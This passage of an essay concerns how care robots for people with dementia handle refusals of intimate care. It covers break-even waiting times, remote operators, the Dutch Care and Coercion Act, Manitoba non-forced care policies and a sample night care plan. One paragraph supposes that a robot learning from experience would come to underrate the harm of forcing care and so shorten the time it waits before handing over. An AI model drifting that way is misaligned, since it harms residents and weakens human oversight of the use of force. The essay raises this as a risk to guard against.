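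The formula assumes that waiting always avoids force, but the woman may refuse the nurse too. If *p* is the chance that she accepts care from whoever comes, the break-even time shrinks to *p* × *c* / *h*. With an even chance, it falls to five hours for the wet pad and two and a half for the turn. It is therefore worth waiting longer for a familiar nurse than for a stranger. The formula also assumes that each hour does the same harm, which is wrong for insulin and for a fall, where one hour may do little harm and the next may be critical. For these tasks, a deadline set by a clinician is more useful than a ratio.

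The result is very sensitive to *c*, the harm of force. If *c* is 24 units instead of 20, the break-even wait for the turn becomes six hours, and the nurse arrives 40 minutes before that. We can't measure which value is right. Choosing one means weighing sore skin against the terror of a woman who doesn't know why a machine is holding her, and people who know her may disagree.

People must therefore set these values and be able to explain them to the woman or her family. A nurse can estimate how much harm a delay would do from the woman's skin and medical history. Her relatives may know how badly she takes being held, and she may have said so herself when she still could.

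The robot is poorly equipped to estimate these values. It can measure moisture and how long she has lain in one position, but not humiliation. If it learned from experience, it would detect a dry pad after each forced change but little of the harm, so its estimate of *c* would gradually fall and the break-even time would shorten. The manufacturer would have little commercial reason to object.

Like a nurse's time limit in a care home, the break-even time marks when a person should be at the bedside to decide. The robot still may not use force once that time has passed. Whoever arranges the care can use the break-even time to work out how quickly someone needs to be able to get there.

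### Somebody who is always awake

Remote operators could solve part of this problem, since staff at a centre can answer day or night. The Spanish robotics network HispaRob describes SANDRo, a one-armed robot whose remote operator can talk to the person and steer the arm. Its tasks include fetching things and examining wounds through a camera, but not intimate care.

After a refusal, an operator with this equipment could hear whether the woman sounds in pain, keep ringing the daughter, find out which nurse is on call or send an ambulance. The operator could also stop the robot from making another offer. But she is a stranger with a partial view and often lacks the authority to override a refusal, so the most useful thing she can do will often be to send somebody to visit.

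She would also need time for these calls. *Telecare Service Use in Northern Ireland* (Al-Obaidi, Jirjees and colleagues, 2022) reports that clients aged 85 and over averaged 86 contacts a year with the centre, counting an alarm and the call back as two. If a robot's owner refused care three times a week, and each refusal led to one call in and one call out, that would add 312 contacts a year. A telecare company that took on care robots without hiring more staff would soon fail to answer calls within a minute.

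### No robot without a responder

One proposal would rule out the worst cases from the start by barring robots from giving physical care where no responder can arrive within the time the task allows. If somebody must reach the woman within two and a half hours because of her skin, and the only nurse comes at 08:00, the robot should not provide her night care.

Dutch law has a similar rule for human carers. The *Besluit zorg en dwang psychogeriatrische en verstandelijk gehandicapte cliënten* (Staatsblad, 2019), a Dutch decree, sets conditions for involuntary care outside institutions, including medication. The care team must first discuss how to supervise the person and how many carers need to be present during the care, and write both into the care plan. A qualified carer must be reachable if the person or their relatives ask for help afterwards. Even when carers act outside the plan, the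 professional in charge must decide how many of them need to be present.

These rules cover planned force, while the proposal concerns robots that are supposed to stop. The decree also requires that a carer be reachable, which is weaker than requiring that one be able to come. A draft on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, said "permanently" reachable, but the final text dropped that word. Still, if the law requires this much preparation before trained people override a refusal in someone's home, it would be strange to require less before leaving a machine there alone.

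The proposal would harm people who have nobody to call. Suppose that a man who lives alone accepts 95% of his nightly pad changes. A rule that keeps the robot out of his flat would prevent about 18 unanswered refusals a year, but he would also lose about 347 changes that he would have accepted. He may have no human carer to replace the robot, and would then have to lie in a wet bed or move into a care home.

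Dutch client and care organisations raised a similar objection to banning restraint at home. They argued that a ban would make it impossible to give some medication and personal care at home, and would push more people into institutions. The government agreed not to rule out any form of involuntary care in advance, and instead set conditions for its use.

The proposal is less severe if "the time that the task allows" varies with the task. A nurse at 08:00 may be soon enough for the man's wet pads, so he could keep the robot. But it could inject his insulin at night only if a nurse could reach him before the prescriber's deadline. The robot could still remind him to take it, because a reminder leaves him no worse off if he says no. A person who understands the risk and prefers an unattended robot to a care home should also be free to choose it, though someone who can't understand the risk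 needs the protection more.

One mobile carer could cover many homes at night, as council alarm teams already do, if the journeys are short enough. In remote areas they may not be, and there the rule would leave some people without a service that people in town could have. That would be unfair, but a council could reduce the unfairness by paying for more responders. If it bought the robots to save on night carers, it would have to spend some of the savings on responders who can come.

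## Deciding in advance what happens after a refusal

A responder who can reach the bed still has to decide what to do. If the woman in the care home refuses her pad change on 12 nights in a month, the robot may hand nearly the same decision to five different care workers, each busy with something else. The people who know her could instead meet in advance and agree what happens when she refuses a pad change.

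### A person or a procedure

So far, escalation has meant calling a person who decides on the spot. Alternatively, the robot and the staff can respond to a refusal by following steps that people agreed on earlier. These might include a second offer after an hour, a visit by a set time and a check for pain the next day. People still make the decisions, but mostly in advance, during the day, with the woman's notes open and her daughter in the room.

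A procedure helps most when the care worker thinks it best to leave the woman alone. If the worker decides that by herself at 02:43 and a sore develops, the family may blame her. If the nurse and the daughter have already agreed that the pad can wait until 05:30, the worker can point to their agreement.

Agreeing in advance to the use of force is much harder to defend than agreeing to wait, because nobody can undo a struggle. If the robot waits, it can still call a carer as soon as something changes.

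### The Dutch "no, unless"

Since January 2020, the Dutch Care and Coercion Act (Wet zorg en dwang, or Wzd) has set a national procedure for care that people resist. It covers people with dementia, an intellectual disability or certain similar conditions who receive professional care in an institution or at home. Under its "no, unless" principle, carers don't give care against a person's resistance unless they have no other way to prevent serious harm. The government's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, a draft memorandum on amending the Act, summarises serious harm as a considerable risk that someone will harm themselves or others. One night in a wet pad would rarely count as serious harm if the person's skin is healthy.

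According to dwangindezorg.nl, an information site about the Act, care that the person resists counts as involuntary even if her representative agrees to it. Since January 2024, the steps have been:

1. Within six weeks of the start of care, the professional responsible for the person's care agrees a care plan with her and her representative. It follows her wishes as far as possible.
2. If any of them sees a risk of serious harm, they look for voluntary alternatives. They discuss how serious and how likely the harm is, what causes the behaviour and whether something less intrusive would work. If she lives at home, they also ask whether her home is suitable, for example whether she would have enough supervision.
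3. If nothing voluntary is enough, the responsible professional consults colleagues from other disciplines. Only then may involuntary treatment go into the plan. The professional sets its duration and a review date in consultation with the person or her representative.
4. A Wzd officer, who oversees involuntary treatment for the care provider, checks every such plan. The officer asks whether the team has avoided involuntary treatment as far as possible and whether the plan fits the harm.
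5. The team reviews the treatment within six months, or after three if the plan has no end date or the parties disagree. The review includes the person or her representative and an expert who isn't involved in her care. She, her representative or a care professional can ask for an earlier one.
6. If the team has already extended the treatment once and still can't phase it out, it should preferably ask an independent expert for advice. If it can't find one, another expert from outside the care team will do.

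Providers who don't want this version may keep using the original 2020 steps. In an emergency that the plan didn't foresee, the responsible professional can authorise involuntary treatment in writing, for at most two weeks.

The full procedure applies to locking in a person who can't decide for herself, restricting her movement, or giving her drugs for her behaviour in a way that departs from the medical guidelines, even if her representative agrees and she doesn't resist. The rule on drugs would be especially useful in a home with care robots, where sedation can be mistaken for acceptance.

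These steps take days or weeks. They determine whether a team may plan to use force, but they don't cover when a night worker should offer a clean pad again. A home would still need a rule for the hours between a refusal at 02:40 and the morning.

### What the Act has changed

So far, the Act has added a lot of paperwork without clearly reducing coercion. Legemaate, Nuijen, Voskes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluatie Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg en Wet zorg en dwang, deel 1*, examined it together with its sister law on compulsory psychiatric care. Everyone involved reported a sharp rise in paperwork, and many couldn't see the point of it. A common complaint was that the laws put too much weight on recording and justifying decisions and too little on trust and contact with clients. Some staff didn't know when the laws applied, and there were too few staff. Goodman and colleagues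 cite Dutch research that also lists obstacles, including lack of time, lack of experience and unfamiliarity with the idea of involuntary care. But carers had begun to think harder about their reasons for involuntary treatment.

In the second part of the evaluation, *Evaluatie Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg en Wet zorg en dwang, deel 2* (2022), Legemaate and colleagues found hardly any progress towards less coercion. They concluded that lawmakers had wrongly assumed that the steps would fit easily into everyday care. The Dutch healthcare authority calculated that the Act had also added large permanent costs. The evaluators wrote that the two laws had "largely failed" as accessible and workable legislation.

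The Minister voor Langdurige Zorg en Sport (2023), who was responsible for long-term care, agreed in a letter to parliament that the laws needed substantial changes. The minister also thought it fair to ask whether legislation can reduce coercion at all, and expected more from giving carers time, knowledge and alternatives to force.

The same letter mentions one encouraging result, from Bakkum, Bisschops and colleagues (2022), who analysed records of involuntary treatment in care for people with intellectual disabilities and found a significant fall after the Act came in. But the study relied on what carers recorded, and a tired carer facing a longer form may record less of the treatment that takes place.

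The latest national figures, by contrast, show a rise in recorded involuntary treatment. ZorgKrant's *Meer registraties over gedwongen zorg in 2025* gives the Dutch health inspectorate's data for providers that reported three years in a row. Nursing homes and home care providers recorded involuntary treatment of almost 2,700 people in 2025, 8% more than in 2024. In disability care, the number rose by 6% to nearly 5,500. Care providers told the inspectorate that staff now recognise and record coercion better, and that more clients have complex problems. They also blamed staff shortages, because temporary workers know the clients less well and may use force sooner.

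The total of 2,700 looks far too low. In the survey of people with dementia receiving home care, done before the Act, 45% of the Dutch participants had received involuntary treatment. The survey used a broad definition and the inspectorate's data are incomplete, but the gap is so large that a great deal of involuntary treatment probably goes unrecorded.

The government is trying to fix the Act. The minister had hoped to send a bill to parliament in the first half of 2024, but the draft only went out for advice in May 2025. According to the Dutch Supreme Court's comments on the draft, *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the bill aims to put clients' legal protection first and make the Wvggz and the Wzd easier to apply.

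Five organisations of care providers and professionals, including ActiZ and Verenso, judged the bill insufficient. Their *Consultatiereactie Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd* (2025) contains 190 proposals for improving the Act. They want a shorter, completely rewritten law that leaves more of the detail to carers. The government planned to submit the bill to parliament in the last quarter of 2026, so Dutch carers are still working under the current Act.

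### A home that banned force

One of the two Manitoba homes that Goodman and colleagues observed went further than the Dutch Act and prohibited forced care. The case of the man whom staff had repeatedly held down prompted the ban. Many workers were off with injuries, and managers were terrified that he would hurt smaller residents. The cost of compensating injured workers also played a part. Goodman and colleagues point out that the home acted because workers were getting hurt, and only later came to see the force itself as wrong.

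After the ban, staff were supposed to back off and find out what the resident objected to. Goodman, Herron and Funk (2024) report in *Non-forced care as harm reduction in long-term residential care* that staff in their wider study had defused potentially violent situations by discovering that a resident was in pain, tired or perhaps reliving a trauma during intimate care. Some workers at the home found it hard at first to walk away from a person who needed help, but over time they came to feel very positive about taking longer and putting the resident's comfort first.

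The researchers credit the policy with fewer staff injuries and better care, but their summary gives no figures. The home also had high staffing levels and low staff turnover, and it involved staff in shaping the policy, so the ban may not be the only cause. A home with one worker for 50 residents couldn't expect the same result just by copying the rule.

Some force also continued under the ban. The two aides who lifted a protesting man to his feet without warning worked on the unit in this home where the researchers observed the policy. Goodman, Herron and Funk therefore describe the ban as harm reduction, a term from drug policy for making a practice less dangerous without ending it. They interviewed only two residents, so they can say little about how residents experienced the ban.

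A health region in the same province has since turned the idea into a written procedure. Under Southern Health-Santé Sud's *Non-forced Care in Personal Care Homes & Transitional Care Units* (2024), no resident receives care against their will, whether or not they have capacity. After a refusal, the nurse on duty looks for the reason, records it and adapts the care if possible. If the refusals continue, nurses check for pain, infection and delirium, ask the resident's representative for ideas, write a care plan and consult the doctor. They keep offering the care as the plan describes and take the hardest cases through an ethics process.

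The policy has no exceptions and sets no limit on how long care can wait. Chancy (2019), an occupational therapist in the region, accepts in the training slides *What to Do When a Person with Dementia Says “No!”* that "sometimes care just doesn't get done for a while". Chancy asks carers to weigh the risks of leaving care undone against those of forcing it, and lists loss of dignity and an unhappy family as risks of both. A care worker can weigh these risks at the bedside, but for a robot, somebody has to specify how many hours care can wait.

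### A plan for one woman and one task

Suppose the care worker who comes after the refusal at 02:40 finds nothing wrong, but over the next 30 nights the woman refuses the robot's first offer 12 times. The nurse checks again for pain, infection and delirium. A night worker has noticed that most refusals happen when the ceiling light is on. The daughter explains that her mother grew up sharing a room with three sisters and always undressed under the covers.

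The three of them might then write the page below. The times are examples, because researchers disagree about how long a person can safely wear a wet pad.

| Room 14 | Night change of a wet pad |
|---|---|
| Signs of refusal | She pushes the arm away, grips the blanket, turns to the wall, stiffens her legs or says "leave me". One sign is enough. |
| Signs of acceptance | She lets go of the blanket or lifts her hip. Silence doesn't count. |
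| After a refusal | The robot stops, covers her and moves out of reach. |
| Offering again | After an hour, and once more at about 05:00, when she often wakes. At most three offers a night, and none while she is asleep. The robot uses the bedside lamp and works under the blanket. |
| How long the pad can wait | Four hours after it gets wet if her skin is healthy, two and a half if it is red. By then, a care worker comes to look at her and decides what to do. |
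| When to call at once | She cries out, guards her hip, or is unusually drowsy or confused. Her skin is broken, or there is stool or blood in the pad. The robot can't cover her. |
| Whom to call | The care worker on shift, then the nurse on call after ten minutes without an answer. The daughter gets a weekly summary and no night calls. |
| No force | The robot never holds, rolls or undresses her while she resists. Care workers don't hold her down to change a wet pad. Nobody sedates her to make the change easier. |
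| Review | After two weeks, then every three months. Sooner after three nights in a row without a change before morning, any skin damage, a new medicine or a hospital stay, or if her daughter or a care worker asks. |
| End date | If nobody renews the plan on time, the robot calls at every refusal. |

If the pad gets wet at 01:30 and she refuses at 02:40, the robot offers again at 03:40 and 05:00. If she still refuses, a care worker arrives by 05:30. If her skin is red, someone arrives by 04:00, so the robot has time for only one more offer.

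The plan does not authorize force in an emergency. If a care worker finds the woman lying in liquid stool with an open sore and still fighting, the worker has to judge whether brief restraint is lawful and necessary, just as she would without a plan. Writing an exception into the robot's rules would again allow it to overpower people when a condition is met.

### The calls that remain

The plan spares the care worker the calls in which the robot would only have asked whether to try again. Suppose that the next 30 nights bring another 12 refusals, and that the woman accepts a later offer on half of those nights:

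| What happens | Nights | Calls without a plan | Calls with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts the first offer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses, then accepts a later offer | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| She refuses until the time limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| She refuses and there is a reason to call at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 6 |

In the earlier queue example, halving every resident's calls would cut the mean wait from 25 minutes to 6 minutes. But nobody has measured how often people with dementia accept a second or third offer from a robot. If the woman accepted a later offer on only two of the ten ordinary nights, the plan would avoid two calls and leave her wet for longer on the other eight nights.

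The care worker's workload would also fall by less than half, because she could have answered some of the avoided calls with a tap on her phone, while most of the remaining six need a visit. The plan also moves calls to later in the night. If a robot finds ten wet pads between 02:00 and 03:00 and ten plans allow similar delays, the remaining calls will bunch together shortly before the morning shift. The nurse can spread them out by staggering the robot's rounds, but shouldn't extend the limit for someone with sore skin to do so.

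A new resident, or someone who has never refused before, has no plan. The robot should still call a human carer the first time they refuse, because nobody has yet found out what is wrong.

### Changed wishes, standing permission and paperwork

A plan made in March may be wrong by June, because the woman might come to like the robot or dread it. The plan still works fairly well because it never overrides what she does on the night. If she accepts at 02:40, the robot changes the pad. If she pushes the robot away, it stops, even if she was expected to accept.

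It is more dangerous if she starts refusing in a different way. As her dementia advances, she may stop pushing and only go rigid, or lie still because resisting has never helped. The robot might record this as a month of successful changes. A sudden drop in refusals should therefore prompt a review, just as a rise would, and somebody should watch a change in person before concluding that she no longer minds.

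The more serious worry is that a plan becomes standing permission for force. Legemaate and colleagues warn that providers can apply the Dutch steps in ways that weaken a client's legal position. The Minister voor Langdurige Zorg en Sport described a similar danger under the sister law for psychiatric care, where staff may stop recognising resistance once a judge has authorised compulsory treatment. The result is "hidden coercion". The same could happen with forced washing in a dementia care plan. Carers would begin by asking whether tonight's wash is necessary, but after two months might only check that it is in the plan.

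The woman's page avoids this by authorising only waiting, offering and calling. If her care team ever decides it must plan for force, it should do so in a separate document for human carers, with outside review like that in the Dutch Act. Nobody should be able to load that document into the robot.

But her page could still become standing permission for neglect. If a care worker comes at 05:30, sees that the woman is asleep and leaves her until the day shift arrives, the care worker has followed the plan. If that happens every night, the woman spends much of her life in wet pads under a plan that everyone approved in writing. The review after three such nights is meant to catch this, but it works only if a manager can't postpone it.

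Paperwork is the objection with the most evidence behind it, but a rough calculation shows when a plan is worth the time. Suppose three people each spend 90 minutes writing the plan and half an hour on each of four reviews in the first year, for a total of 10.5 hours. If the plan prevents six calls every 30 nights, or about 73 a year, and each call would have taken 12 minutes, it saves 14.6 hours. The plan breaks even at about one avoided call a week, or two refusals a week if half of them end in a later yes.

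If the avoided calls were mostly two-minute questions, the plan would save only about two and a half hours and take far more than that. It might still be worthwhile because it uses daytime hours to prevent interruptions at night. People at the meeting may also find that the ceiling light was the problem, in which case some of the refusals would stop. In the letter, the minister writes of care in general that voluntary care often takes less time than care a person resists, which may need several workers.

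For a resident who refuses once a month, a full plan would mostly add paperwork, and the robot should just call a carer. If a resident refuses several times a week, the home can reduce the work by having the robot log the times and offers automatically. Staff would then only have to write down what the robot can't record, such as why they think the resident refused and what finally persuaded her.
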